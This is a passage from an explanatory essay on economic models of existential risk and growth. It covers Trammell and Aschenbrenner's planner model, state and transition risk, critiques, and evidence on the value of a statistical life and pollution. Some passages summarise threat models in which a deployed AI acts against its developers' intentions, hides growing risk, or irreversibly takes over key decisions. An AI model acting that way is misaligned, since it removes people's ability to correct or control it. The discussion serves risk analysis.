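Trammell and Aschenbrenner also consider a version of the model with more effective safeguards. Each unit of consumption carries some risk, and each unit of safety goods adds another independent layer of protection. If one layer halves the risk, ten layers cut it about a thousandfold. The planner then needs to add layers only gradually, and x falls in proportion to 1/t instead of exponentially. With the simulation's values for γ and growth, the hazard falls by 1 per cent a year in the long run, which halves it every 69 years. Yet ten layers for each unit of consumption already require a safety share of 91 per cent, and the share still tends to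 100 per cent.

The model produces the same broad pattern for a wide class of hazard functions. If consumption grows without limit on the planner's path, its marginal utility goes to zero, so the planner would sacrifice a little more consumption to reduce any remaining hazard. The hazard must therefore go to zero as well. But if safety is hard enough to achieve, the planner may prefer to keep consumption from growing without limit. And if the hazard is proportional to A times x, which makes α and β equal, the chance of long-run survival on the planner's path is zero.

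### Aschenbrenner's earlier model

In the two-sector model of the 2019 draft and the 2020 working paper, the danger comes from consumption, C. Safety goods, H, such as laboratory protection or more reliable locks on nuclear weapons, offset it. Aschenbrenner's draft gives the hazard rate as

δ = δ̄ C^ε H^(−β).

The exponent ε measures how strongly consumption raises the hazard, and β now measures how strongly safety goods lower it. C and H are totals for the whole society, because the danger of an escaped pathogen depends on the total amount of hazardous biotechnology, not the amount per person.

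If both totals double, the hazard changes by a factor of 2 to the power of ε − β. Aschenbrenner calls ε − β the scale effect, which measures how fragile the world is. With ε at 0.4 and β at 0.3, each doubling raises the hazard by 7 per cent. If society keeps fixed fractions of its workers and scientists in safety, the sign of the scale effect determines how the hazard changes over time. If it is negative, the hazard falls exponentially and humanity has a positive chance of survival. If it is zero, the hazard stays constant, and if it is positive, the hazard rises without limit.

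A planner can do better than fixed fractions by moving people into safety as consumption grows. When the scale effect is negative, the planner does this only if γ exceeds 1 by some margin, much as in Jones's model of life-saving goods. Below that margin, the planner moves workers and scientists out of the safety sector because risk is falling fast enough without them. Risk follows an inverted U when the scale effect is positive but moderate. It rises at first, then falls once the planner's shift of people into safety outweighs the scale effect.

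In the newer model, the hazard always rises when x is fixed, at α times the growth rate of technology, so α plays the role that ε − β played before. This makes the survival result more impressive, because it no longer depends on a world that gets safer as it grows. But the newer model has only one kind of technology. Inventions arrive in a fixed order, each with its own mixture of benefits and dangers, and society can't choose to develop vaccines before the tools for engineering pathogens. In Aschenbrenner's version, society could choose between research on consumption and research on safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that real technological development is at least partly directed, but they take their sequence of technologies as given and make no claim about how it came about.

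### Does the new model answer Thorstad?

Thorstad's criticism of the earlier model dates from his *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), and *High risk, low reward* sets it out in detail. He grants that consumption drives climate risk, since people burn fuel to consume. But the people most worried about existential risk fear rogue artificial intelligence and sophisticated bioterrorism, dangers that grow with machine learning and the ability to synthesise biological materials. Slowing these technologies might reduce the dangers a lot, while cutting consumption would do little.

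He considers an obvious fix, replacing consumption and safety goods in the hazard formula with the two kinds of technology. He doubts that the results would still hold, because technology in Aschenbrenner's model is an input to production while consumption is an output, and a theorem about outputs may not hold for inputs.

He also doubts that shifting people into safety work would reduce every risk. More workers cannot stop a large asteroid with today's technology. Society would have to develop a way of deflecting it, and Ord and others think that such research would be a bad idea, because people could also use the technology to steer asteroids towards the Earth. (Asteroids are a natural risk and so fall outside these models, but the difficulty is a general one. Research on dangerous pathogens has both uses too.)

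In a footnote, Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply only that they believe the current model "is robust to this criticism". They do not explain why, but they must mean that technology now enters the hazard function directly. The results therefore concern a hazard that rises with technology, A, and do not depend on an analogy between consumption and technology.

The 2024 paper also covers the possibility that danger comes from developing technologies rather than having them, known as transition risk. The authors multiply the hazard by a power of the speed at which A is increasing. If technology grows at a constant percentage rate, the speed of its growth is proportional to its level, so the planner faces the same problem as before with a larger α. The Kuznets curve remains as long as β is larger than this new α. Thorstad's claim that technological growth is the real source of danger is therefore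 compatible with the curve.

That answers his first complaint, but his second still applies because the new model assumes that giving up consumption increases safety. With C in place of x, the formula shows that more advanced technology makes the world safer at a given level of consumption. *The Economics of p(doom)* writes the newer hazard as a function of consumption and x, with no separate term for technology. The more general results rest on a similar assumption, that the hazard is zero when a society devotes everything to safety.

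How well the model fits depends on the danger. A ban on deploying a powerful AI system reduces consumption and plausibly lowers risk, as the model requires. Once someone has published a method for making a deadly pathogen, reducing consumption cannot undo the publication, though spending on detection and vaccines still helps. If safety research creates new dangers, the hazard might rise as x falls, which the formula does not allow.

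The survival result would fail if technology left behind even a small hazard that no amount of sacrifice could remove. At 0.01 per cent a year, the cumulative hazard would reach 1 after 10,000 years and keep growing, so the chance of surviving for ever would be zero at any value of γ. A society might still last a very long time, which would be good enough for most purposes. But β > α is an assumption about what future safety measures can achieve, and neither economic theory nor the value of γ gives a reason to believe it. Thorstad is right that the argument for the time of perils needs support for this assumption.

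He also doubts that real societies will do what the planner would. A comment in the online discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* made a similar point about the 2019 draft, that fear of falling behind a rival can drive spending on war and dangerous technology however rich people are. The rebuilt model is as open to this objection as the old one, because its planner has no rivals.

### The revision of December 2025

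The 2024 paper opens with a simpler model that has no planner. The hazard depends on technology alone, and it may eventually fall because later inventions make the world safer. The paper then presents the Kuznets curve as a reason to expect safety even if every new technology adds danger. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give the two ideas equal standing in the abstract of their December 2025 revision. They also add a criticism of earlier work that compares the benefits of growth with its dangers in "static settings where stagnation is perfectly safe", objecting that stagnation is not safe if some risky technology already exists.

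The revision also considers transition risk together with state risk, which comes from remaining at a given level of technology. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter, quotes the key passage. Development involves experiments, and if two dangerous experiments at once are more than twice as risky as one, then faster growth raises transition risk while lowering state risk. Unlimited speed may then no longer be the safest course, but neither is standing still if existing technology already carries some danger. Gan cites a 2026 version for the same distinction between risk that builds up with time and risk that builds up with progress.

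The 2024 paper already contained most of these elements, so the change is largely in emphasis, but it affects how one would test the theory. The wealth effect requires γ to be above 1 and predicts that the safety share will rise. Technological solutions can lower risk without either. If existential risk fell mainly because of cheap vaccines or better pathogen detection, the share of potential consumption given up for safety could stay the same.

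## Does faster growth lower total risk, and what if policy is poor?

A society that develops faster reaches dangerous technologies sooner, but it also spends less time with each of them. Whether that makes it safer overall depends on where the danger comes from.

State risk is the risk a society faces for as long as it stays at a given level of technology. Nuclear arsenals are an example, because each year they are kept ready for use brings some chance of war, even if nobody invents anything new. Transition risk comes from developing a new technology, whenever that happens. If a laboratory creates a new pathogen to study how it spreads, the danger comes from the experiment itself, and waiting ten years to run it doesn't reduce that danger.

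Gan credits the distinction between state risk and transition risk to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and applies it to AI. A deployed model may act against its developers' intentions in any month, so state risk accumulates over time. Training a stronger model, whose properties nobody yet knows, adds transition risk once for each advance. Slowing down therefore adds state risk and leaves transition risk unchanged.

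### Less time at each level

Trammell and Aschenbrenner begin with state risk alone and without a planner. The hazard depends only on the level of technology, A, and society passes through the same levels in the same order whatever its speed. Cumulative risk is the hazard added up over time, but one can also add it up over levels of technology:

∫ δ(A) dt = ∫ δ(A) × (1/Ȧ) dA.

Ȧ is the speed at which technology advances, so 1/Ȧ is the time society spends on each unit of progress. The right-hand side multiplies the yearly hazard at each level of technology by the time spent there. Faster progress shortens that time without changing the hazard at each level. If a dangerous stretch of technology carries a hazard of 0.2 per cent a year, crossing it in 50 years adds 0.1 to cumulative risk, and crossing it in 25 adds 0.05.

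Faster growth makes the yearly hazard climb more steeply, so a society may look more dangerous to the people living in it, but the hazard also peaks and falls earlier. Faster growth therefore lowers cumulative risk if that risk is finite. If it is infinite, a temporary burst of progress makes no difference, because subtracting a finite amount from an infinite sum leaves it infinite. A permanent acceleration can make the sum finite. Suppose the hazard is 1/A, where A is the level of technology. If A grows in proportion to time, the hazard falls too slowly for its sum to be finite, but if A grows with the square of time, the sum is finite and survival becomes possible.

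The extra technology has to last, however. If society later loses it, the boom can raise cumulative risk, because people spend some time at a more dangerous level of technology and then return to the level they would have been at anyway.

Permanent stagnation makes catastrophe certain in this model, because the hazard stays constant and above zero. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The hazard may have been much lower then, but humanity would have to go through the nuclear standoffs again, and if the world were set back often enough, one of them would presumably end in catastrophe.

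The result applies only when everything speeds up at once. Speeding up vaccines while holding back methods for engineering pathogens may well reduce pandemic risk more than any change in the overall pace of research.

### A ten-year leap

Faster growth has two more advantages when a planner sets policy. It makes people richer sooner, and richer people will give up more for safety. Expecting faster growth also makes the future worth more, which justifies larger sacrifices for safety even before the growth arrives.

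Trammell and Aschenbrenner illustrate the gain with a leap in 2024 that raises technology by 22 per cent, as much as ten years of growth at 2 per cent. Society skips the risk of those ten years, which adds up to about 0.011. This raises the chance of surviving for ever from about 65 per cent by about 0.7 percentage points. The leap is an idealisation, because research takes time. If society made the same progress in five years, the gain would be about half as large.

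The gain also comes late. Just after the leap, the yearly hazard is 22 per cent higher than it would otherwise have been. On the simulation's numbers, a society that leaps ahead is slightly less likely than one that does not to have survived to any given date in roughly the next century. In the forum discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a commenter called riceissa noticed that faster growth in the 2019 draft similarly seemed to raise the risk of extinction over the next hundred years.

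The same problem affects the argument about stagnation. A commenter in *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to x risk and growth* suggested that stagnation might be better if risk is low today and the peak ahead is very high. In the simulation, a world that froze its technology in 2024 would be more likely than a growing world to survive to any given date before about 2300, and less likely to survive to any date after that. The frozen world would last about 900 more years on average. A higher peak would push the crossover later. The case for speed therefore depends on caring about a very distant future or on wanting the extra consumption.

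If γ is below 1, catastrophe is certain whether or not the economy grows, and growth can make it come sooner. With γ at 0.5, humanity would last about 200 years on average once the hazard levels off, compared with about 4,000 years if technology stayed at the simulation's 1949 level.

But if γ is above 1, growth that merely slows down can also rule out survival for ever. Suppose technology grew as a power of time, t^k, instead of exponentially. Even with a planner, survival for ever would then be possible only if

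k > (β + γ − 1) / ((β − α)(γ − 1)).

With the simulation's numbers, the threshold is 5, so technology that grew with the fourth power of time would be too slow.

### When development itself is dangerous

To include transition risk, Trammell and Aschenbrenner let the hazard depend on the speed of development as well:

δ = δ̄ A^α Ȧ^ζ x^β.

The exponent ζ (zeta) measures how strongly the hazard responds to speed. If society doubles its speed and leaves its safety policy unchanged, the yearly hazard at each level of technology is multiplied by 2^ζ, but society spends half as long at that level. The table shows how this changes the total risk of advancing through a given range of technology.

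| ζ | Yearly hazard at double speed | Time needed | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | unchanged | half | half |
| 0.5 | 1.4 times | half | 0.7 times |
| 1 | 2 times | half | unchanged |
| 1.5 | 2.8 times | half | 1.4 times |
| 2 | 4 times | half | 2 times |

Without a policy response, faster development lowers cumulative risk if ζ is below 1 and raises it if ζ is above 1. ζ might be above 1 if, for example, running two risky experiments at once overstretches the people supervising them.

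Jones's 2016 "Russian roulette" model is the case where ζ is exactly 1 (and α is −1). Each proportional advance in technology carries the same danger, however fast it happens. If doubling technology brings a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe, it does so whether the doubling takes ten years or a hundred. The only way to avoid further risk is to stop advancing, which Jones's planner eventually does when γ is above 1. Riceissa compared this kind of risk to rain whose drops hang motionless in the air, so running through it doesn't keep you any drier.

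Faster growth can lower total risk when a planner sets policy. Running several dangerous experiments at once raises the hazard, so each sacrifice removes more of it and the planner sacrifices more. In the model, once the planner has begun to make sacrifices, a brief acceleration lowers cumulative risk if ζ is below 1 + β/(γ − 1), which is 5 when β is 2 and γ is 1.5.

This threshold is probably too high. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that their formula lets one precaution cover any number of simultaneous experiments. Monitoring wastewater for new diseases works like that, but every laboratory needs its own protective equipment. The higher threshold also applies only after the planner starts making sacrifices, around 2049 in the simulation, so the threshold for an acceleration today is still 1.

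In the forum discussion in May 2020, Trammell guessed that transition risk makes up a small part of today's danger. If the current hazard is 1 per cent a century, he thought, most of it comes from things that already exist, such as nuclear stockpiles and an unstable climate, and stopping growth might lower it to 0.8 per cent. Riceissa had expected stopping growth to have a much larger effect. Riceissa started from Toby Ord's estimate of about 19 per cent for human-made risks over the next hundred years, removed AI and unforeseen technologies, reduced the figure for engineered pandemics, and arrived at between 0.3 and 4 per cent.

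Trammell attributed Ord's estimate mostly to technologies that people will develop later in the century. He is right about the hazard at the time, but a permanent halt would also prevent those technologies, so riceissa's comparison is the relevant one for the coming century. Stagnation would still not be safe in the long run because, as another commenter, Alex HT, pointed out, even a risk of 1 per cent a century leads to extinction after enough centuries.

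### The safest speed

Trammell and Aschenbrenner write in their December 2025 revision that when both kinds of risk are present, the growth rate that minimises risk is usually positive. That rate may be finite if the hazard rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation, but it stays above zero "as long as there is any state risk at all", according to the passage 2PM quotes.

Suppose state risk is 0.1 per cent a year at any growth rate, and transition risk is also 0.1 per cent a year when technology grows at 2 per cent, but rises with the square of the growth rate.

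| Growth of technology | Years to double | State risk per year | Transition risk per year | Cumulative risk of doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69 | 0.1% | 0.025% | 0.087 |
| 2% | 35 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.069 |
| 4% | 17 | 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.087 |

The safest rate is 2 per cent, where the two risks are equal. With four times as much state risk it would be 4 per cent, and with a quarter as much it would be 1 per cent. Below the safest rate, faster growth increases consumption and reduces risk, so society has no reason to slow it. Above that rate, faster growth also increases risk, so society has to choose between more consumption and less risk.

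The safest rate may be high, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner suggest, or low. If AI's main danger comes from training new systems, and simultaneous projects make one another more dangerous, the safest pace for AI could be well below the present one even if the economy as a whole should grow faster. To decide, we would need estimates of both risks and of how transition risk changes with speed, but the available figures are guesses.

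### Three caveats

Trammell and Aschenbrenner attached three caveats to the 2024 version of their argument. First, the argument does not weaken the case for regulating the use of risky technologies, because one of the main ways growth lowers risk in their model is by bringing severe regulation sooner. They add that nothing in their paper supports opposing any large sacrifice for safety, a view they say might be read into the investor Marc Andreessen's 2023 manifesto. Second, faster development has an ambiguous effect on risk when the danger comes from development itself. Third, where policy strengthens the case for speed, they assume that policy is optimal.

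Some of their readers have been less careful and warn against slowing down, although the planner in the model does slow down and eventually gives up most of what society could consume. *AI acceleration*, an article about the paper in the newsletter Faster, Please!, accepts targeted regulation but ends by suggesting that slowing AI "may be the biggest risk of all". 2PM tells executives to express caution in steering, "not in braking".

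### Safety on a fixed timetable

The assumption of good policy is the most important of the three caveats, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example of how the result can fail without it. The hazard is A times x, but nobody chooses x. It falls on a fixed timetable, whatever happens to technology:

x = 1/(1 + t)².

Here x can represent laws, institutions and safety tools that improve with time alone. Technology grows as (1 + t)^k, so the hazard is (1 + t)^(k−2). Its sum over time is finite only if k is below 1.

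With k at 0.5, cumulative risk is 2 and humanity has a 14 per cent chance of surviving for ever. If technology speeds up so that k is 1.5, the hazard still falls towards zero, but too slowly for humanity to have any chance of surviving for ever. Stagnation is safer than growth in this example. If technology stays at its starting level, cumulative risk is 1 and the chance of survival is 37 per cent, because safety keeps improving while no new technology adds to the danger.

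Bad policy does not always produce this reversal. Suppose a government always spends far too little on safety, but bases its spending only on the country's level of technology. The hazard is then higher at every level, but a faster society spends less time at each one, so speed still lowers cumulative state risk. Speed becomes harmful when safety depends on calendar time and cannot keep up with technology.

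Riceissa cited two arguments that slower growth could reduce the risk from AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argues that people can divide the work of building unsafe AI among many teams more easily than the work of making AI safe. He also expects additional computing power to help unsafe AI more. If he is right, slower growth gives safety research a better chance to keep up. Wei Dai, another writer on AI risk, argues that safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI and gets less effort, so slower growth would leave more time to deal with the danger. Alex HT replied that what matters is how much people spend on safety, not how much time they have, and that extra time does not necessarily help a poor and reckless society. Both points can be true, because some research takes years even when money is plentiful, but extra time helps only if somebody uses it for safety.

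Ben Snodin lists Yudkowsky's argument among the strongest objections to Aschenbrenner's earlier model. In *Existential risk and growth deep dive 2*, which he wrote in consultation with Trammell, he argues that the real path of risk will depend on which technologies arrive and in what order, how dangerous they are, and how robust important institutions are. A formula with two fixed exponents can't capture this. For instance, safety measures might be weak now and powerful later, or people might switch from dangerous products to safer ones.

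Snodin concludes that the paper should change people's views only a little on most of its main claims, including that faster growth lowers risk. He is more confident that richer people would do well to spend more on preventing catastrophe. The 2024 model resolves some of his other objections, such as those about population growth, but its hazard function still has fixed exponents, so his criticism of them still applies.

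### Rival states and rival firms

The planner also chooses for the whole world, which no government does. In the forum discussion, kbog wrote in August 2020 that competition between states could change the results more than underspending on safety alone would. In November 2020, the commenter Buck posted a longer criticism by Carl Shulman, who wrote that the model was "assuming away approximately all of the problem". Such a planner would spend nothing on nuclear weapons, and after the SARS outbreak would have prepared well enough to stop COVID-19. Real countries get only a fraction of the benefit when they make the world safer, and politicians care more about their own terms of office.

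The model can include part of this objection. Suppose the world consists of ten equal countries, each contributing a tenth of the hazard and caring only about its own people. A country that makes a sacrifice bears all of it but receives only a tenth of the benefit, so it waits until the benefit to the world is ten times the sacrifice. On a rough calculation with the simulation's numbers, sacrifices then begin about 80 years later, risk peaks about five times as high, and the chance of surviving for ever falls from 65 per cent to around 10 per cent.

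The Kuznets curve still appears in this divided world, and risk falls at the same rate in the long run. Faster growth still lowers cumulative risk because each country's policy depends on its technology. But humanity loses most of its chance of survival, and better cooperation would help far more than a ten-year leap.

An arms race, which also worried Shulman, is worse because fear of conquest makes countries pay for weapons and technologies that endanger everyone. The wealth effect may even increase this spending. If people would lose nearly everything they value in a defeat, richer people will pay more to avoid it, just as they will pay more to avoid extinction.

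A commenter replying below Shulman's comment on Snodin's post argued that neglect of future generations limits safety spending more than neglect of other countries does. If the United States cared about the rest of the world as much as about itself, its willingness to pay for safety might rise about tenfold. If it cared about future generations as much as about the present one, the increase would be many times larger. The commenter also worried more about ordinary carelessness for profit among AI and biotechnology firms and their regulators than about arms races. Someone responded that caring about the distant future also raises the stakes of winning. When only the United States had nuclear weapons, some scientists advocated a preemptive war because they feared lasting totalitarianism.

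Governments probably spend too little on preventing catastrophes. Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that standard cost-benefit analysis already justifies much more spending, without any special concern for the distant future. The example of the ten countries shows that underspending alone does not make slower growth safer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that slowing growth reduces cumulative risk only if policy fails badly enough, and for long enough, to outweigh the benefits of growth. Rivalry could cause such a failure if each advance in technology made countries race harder.

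### Too late to buy safety

The model's planner can tighten safety at any time, and the hazard falls at once. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, however, Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner expect an AI that outperforms people at all economically valuable work to take over the most important decisions, partly because competition would force firms to hand them over. They also expect the takeover to be irreversible, so people couldn't tighten safety afterward and would have to get the AI's goals right beforehand.

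If people got the AI's goals wrong, they might not find out for some time. Growiec and Prettner include cases in which the risk grows unnoticed, or in which the AI becomes dangerous only after it learns something new or gains a new capability. By then, being richer would not help, because people could no longer change the AI's goals. In the model's terms, x would be fixed, and if its value left a lasting hazard, catastrophe would eventually follow at any level of wealth.

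Alex HT argued that the prospect of such a lock-in could favor either slower or faster growth. Slower growth would leave more time to prepare, while faster growth might make society richer and more concerned with safety by the time the lock-in happened. Which is better depends on whether wealth can grow enough before then.

If the critical period is short, growth at ordinary rates cannot make society rich enough in time to start giving up consumption for safety. Gan models an 18-month period that begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when it outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At 2 per cent growth, consumption rises by only 3 per cent in that time. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, the planner makes a first sacrifice of consumption only after its benefit relative to its cost has more than doubled, which takes 25 years. Over 18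 months, that ratio would rise by less than 5 per cent.

A defender of the curve could reply that AI would speed up growth as well, but most of that growth would come after AI had automated most work, when the dangerous systems already existed. Growiec and Prettner think output could eventually grow by 20 to 30 per cent a year. At 25 per cent, technology would advance as far in a little over two years as it does in 25 years of the simulation. Legislatures, courts and treaty negotiations would not speed up in proportion.

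The size of the risk matters too. Gan assumes a 75 per cent chance of an irreversible loss of control during those 18 months at full speed. The figure is a judgement taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. It corresponds to a cumulative risk of 1.39, more than three times the total over all future time in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation.

In Gan's scenario, a delay of at most a year makes people much safer if the developer uses it to research how to protect later models. If the developer then follows its usual path of development, with spare computing power still going to safety, the risk falls to 8 per cent, even if safety research is considerably less productive than Gan's central estimate. If the developer instead paused and used all its computing power to serve customers, state risk would continue and nobody would have learned how to reduce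 it.

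## Do richer societies in fact spend a larger share on safety?

A planner with γ above 1 would give up a growing share of consumption for safety as society grew richer. Economists can check whether real people do the same by studying how workers, drivers and voters trade money against danger. The most direct evidence is how the value of a statistical life changes as incomes rise.

### What the elasticity has to be

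The income elasticity of the value of a statistical life is the percentage by which that value grows when income grows by one per cent. *The Income Elasticity of the Value per Statistical Life* (Hammitt and Robinson, 2011) starts from an average American income of $46,000 and a value of a statistical life of $6.3 million. On these figures, an American would pay $630, or 1.4 per cent of income, to avoid a one-in-10,000 risk of dying within the year. The table shows what share of income people with other incomes would pay for the same protection. The average income in sub-Saharan Africa was about $1,900, and the last column applies the paper's formula to twice the American income.

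| Elasticity | Income $1,900 | Income $46,000 | Income $92,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7% | 1.4% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 1.4% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| 1.5 | 0.3% | 1.4% | 1.9% |
| 2 | 0.06% | 1.4% | 2.7% |

If the elasticity is above one, people offer a larger share of their income for the same protection as they get richer. If it is below one, they still offer more dollars, but a smaller share. Actual spending also depends on what safety costs and how much danger remains, so an elasticity above one supports the prediction that the share will rise but doesn't prove it.

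The growth models need an elasticity somewhat above one. Their utility function implies that

elasticity = γ + (a year's consumption) / (value of a life-year).

If a life-year is worth four times a year's consumption, the second term is 0.25. Adding that to Trammell and Aschenbrenner's γ of 1.5 gives an elasticity of 1.75 today, and adding it to their survival threshold, a γ of 1, gives 1.25. As people get richer, the second term shrinks and the elasticity should fall towards γ, but never below it.

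### Wages for dangerous work

Most estimates of the value of a statistical life come from wages. If similar workers earn $400 more a year in an industry where one extra worker in 10,000 dies each year, the implied value is $4 million. Costa and Kahn (2003), in *Changes in the Value of Life, 1940-1980*, made this comparison for the United States at five points in time. They matched census data on full-time male workers aged 18 to 45 with death rates by industry, and controlled for education, race, marital status, state and other characteristics.

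The value of a statistical life rose from about $1 million in 1940 to between $4 million and $5 million in 1980, in 1990 dollars. Comparing this rise with the growth in national income per person gives an elasticity of 1.5 or 1.7, depending on the form of the wage equation. Work also became much safer over those decades, mostly because deaths fell within individual industries rather than because men moved to safer ones. The extra pay for each unit of risk rose, which suggests that workers wanted more safety. It should have fallen if employers had merely found cheaper ways to prevent accidents.

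But each elasticity comes from a line fitted to only five points. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the lower estimate runs from 0.9 to 2.1, which includes one. When Costa and Kahn used workers' wages instead of national income, the estimates hardly changed but the intervals became much wider.

In *Is Survival a Luxury Good?*, Hammitt, Liu and Liu (2022) used yearly data on more than 10,000 workers in Taiwan from 1982 to 1997. The value of a statistical life grew fivefold while household earnings rose by 60 per cent. Attributing the whole increase to income gives an income elasticity between two and five.

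They do not trust that figure because workers choose their jobs, and the value inferred from a worker's pay depends partly on that choice. To correct for this, they estimated how wages varied with risk in each year, used the result to calculate a value for each worker, and related those values to the workers' household incomes and other characteristics. The elasticity fell to between 0.65 and 0.91. They warn that Costa and Kahn's estimate has the same weakness.

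### Comparisons between people

Viscusi and Masterman (2017), in *Income Elasticities and Global Values of a Statistical Life*, combined 953 estimates from 68 labour-market studies in the United States and 13 other countries. The income elasticity of the value of a statistical life was 0.72 for the United States and 1.08 elsewhere. Correcting for the tendency of researchers and journals to discard results that look too low reduced the American figure to 0.52 and barely changed the other. Their method gives each study its own baseline, so the elasticities come mainly from comparing groups within a study, not rich countries with poor ones.

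Surveys that ask people what they would pay for a lower risk of death give similar results. *The Income Elasticity of Global Values of a Statistical Life* (Masterman and Viscusi, 2018) found an income elasticity of about 0.55 in richer countries and 1.0 in poorer ones.

The OECD's *Potential VSL adjustment factors*, a chapter of a 2025 report, contains a larger and newer collection of 3,870 wage-based and survey estimates of the value of a statistical life (VSL) from 49 countries. Most of its elasticities are around one or slightly above, but for high-income countries alone they range from −0.6 to 1.5. The elasticity based only on changes within countries over time was 1.6, but this estimate is very imprecise, with a confidence interval from −1.5 to 4.8.

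The last column of the next table subtracts 0.25 from each elasticity to give a rough γ.

| Source | Comparison | Elasticity | Rough γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costa and Kahn | United States, 1940–1980 | 1.5 to 1.7 | 1.25 to 1.45 |
| Hammitt and colleagues, corrected | Taiwan, 1982–1997 | 0.65 to 0.91 | 0.4 to 0.65 |
| Viscusi and Masterman | Workers in the United States | 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.25 to 0.45 |
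| Viscusi and Masterman | Workers elsewhere | about 1.1 | 0.85 |
| Masterman and Viscusi | Surveys in richer countries | 0.55 | 0.3 |
| OECD | 49 countries | 1.0 to 1.1 | 0.75 to 0.85 |

Only Costa and Kahn's estimate puts γ above the survival threshold.

### Why the estimates disagree

Many things besides income change over several decades. Costa and Kahn point out that a worker who expects a longer and healthier retirement has more to lose from an accident. Attitudes to danger may change too. A study that attributes the whole increase in the value of life to income will then overstate the income elasticity.

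Comparisons between people can instead understate how much the value of life rises with income. Someone's income in a given year is partly luck, and survey respondents often misreport it, which hides some of the effect of lasting wealth. Researchers can also distort comparisons between countries. Viscusi and Masterman found that studies outside the United States reported a higher average value of life than American ones ($15.6 million against $13.0 million), although the workers in those studies earned about a third less. They attribute this to researchers abroad treating American results as the benchmark, which makes the value of life look less sensitive to income than it is.

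Hammitt and Robinson suggest that the elasticity may also actually be higher at low incomes. Someone who can barely afford food has little left to spend on small reductions in risk, so the first increases in income make a large difference. That would explain why estimates are high in growing economies and low in countries that are already rich. But it would weaken the case for the Kuznets curve, which depends on how people behave as they become far richer than anyone is now. The growth models allow the elasticity to fall with income, but not as low as 0.5.

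Their defenders can point to Kniesner, Viscusi and Ziliak (2010), who used better data on workplace deaths and followed the same American workers over time. They also found that the elasticity falls with income, but only from 2.2 near the bottom of the wage distribution to 1.2 near the top. Hammitt and colleagues add that the elasticity can be lower than γ if people can change how much they work. A high γ is therefore still possible, but most evidence from rich countries suggests that willingness to pay for safety grows no faster than income.

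### Research and patents

The evidence from research seems to support the theory better. Jones reported the following figures in a 2013 summary for the National Bureau of Economic Research and again in the published version of *Life and Growth*. Health's share of American research and development spending rose from about 7 per cent in 1960 to more than 25 per cent in 2006, with a similar rise in other rich countries. The medical share of American patents grew from 4 per cent in 1963 to more than 13 per cent in 1999.

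Part of the first increase comes from measuring health research as a share of all research spending. In 1960, the American government was spending heavily on military and space research, which made the health share look small. But total research spending was about 2.5 per cent of GDP in both years, so health research also rose as a share of GDP, from under 0.2 to over 0.6 per cent, which is a real shift towards the life-saving sector in Jones's model.

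Wealth may not have caused the shift toward medical research. Molecular biology gave medical researchers far more to work on, and insurance guaranteed a market for what they invented. The number of patents also depends on what the law allows, and in 1980 the US Supreme Court allowed patents on genetically engineered organisms. Much medical research also aims to relieve pain or disability rather than to extend life.

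Clancy lists further signs of a "pivot to safety", including a sharp rise since 1970 in what Americans pay to comply with major health, safety and environmental rules, and more research into alternative energy. He describes this evidence as correlational. All of these increased as incomes rose, but so did many other things.

### Which pollutants turned

Economists can also test this with pollution, because they can compare many countries at different incomes. In their 1991 paper, Grossman and Krueger found that sulphur dioxide and smoke in cities increased with income up to about $4,000 to $5,000 per person, in 1985 dollars, and then declined. Their 1995 follow-up added river pollution, including sewage bacteria and heavy metals. Most of the pollutants peaked before income reached $8,000. Grossman and Krueger suspected that pollution declined because richer citizens demanded stricter rules,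 and did not think the decline was automatic.

For carbon dioxide, by contrast, Holtz-Eakin and Selden (1995) found no peak within their data. They estimated that emissions per person would peak at an income of about $35,000 under one form of their equation and above $8 million under another. Emissions have since fallen in the United States and much of Europe, helped by cheap gas, wind and solar power as well as by policy, but world emissions were still rising in 2024.

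Even the results for sulphur are fragile. Stern and Common (2001) found a peak at about $9,000 per person using only rich countries, but at about $101,000 when they included the rest of the world. Harbaugh, Levinson and Wilson (2002) used the kind of data Grossman and Krueger had used, with corrections and ten more years of observations, and found that small changes in the sample or the equation could move the peak or make it disappear.

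Stern's 2004 review explains why this happens. Income and emissions both follow long trends, and two trending series can seem related when neither affects the other. Countries also differ in geography, fuel supplies and government, which may be correlated with income. Stern notes that some developing countries adopted rich countries' pollution standards after only a short delay. If poor and rich countries clean up at about the same time, new technology and imitation explain the improvement better than wealth does.

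Spending figures also suggest that pollution fell because of better technology. Official estimates put American spending on pollution control at a little under 2 per cent of GDP in both the mid-1970s and the early 1990s, yet the air became much cleaner over that period. This fits Brock and Taylor's model, in which advances in abatement technology drive the fall in pollution, at least as well as it fits Stokey's.

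### What the world spends on existential risk

Ord's 2020 estimate of about $100 million a year leaves out the output that societies forgo because of regulation, which could be much larger. If controls on nuclear materials and rules for laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens reduced world output by just 0.1 per cent, the loss would be about $115 billion a year, more than a thousand times Ord's figure. Measuring that loss would require estimating what people would have consumed without the rules and deciding how much of the difference to count as protection against existential catastrophe.

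Direct spending on AI safety is easier to see, and it has grown. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had a budget of about £66 million (nearly $90 million) a year in 2025. That is almost as much as Ord's figure for worldwide spending on all existential risks five years earlier, although some of the institute's work concerns lesser dangers. Open Philanthropy, a large American funder now called Coefficient Giving, announced in February 2025 that it planned to give about $40 million over five months for technical AI safety research.

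Judging by these sums, governments and philanthropists together spend hundreds of millions of dollars a year on AI safety. Even $1 billion a year would be less than 0.001 per cent of world output, which is about $115 trillion.

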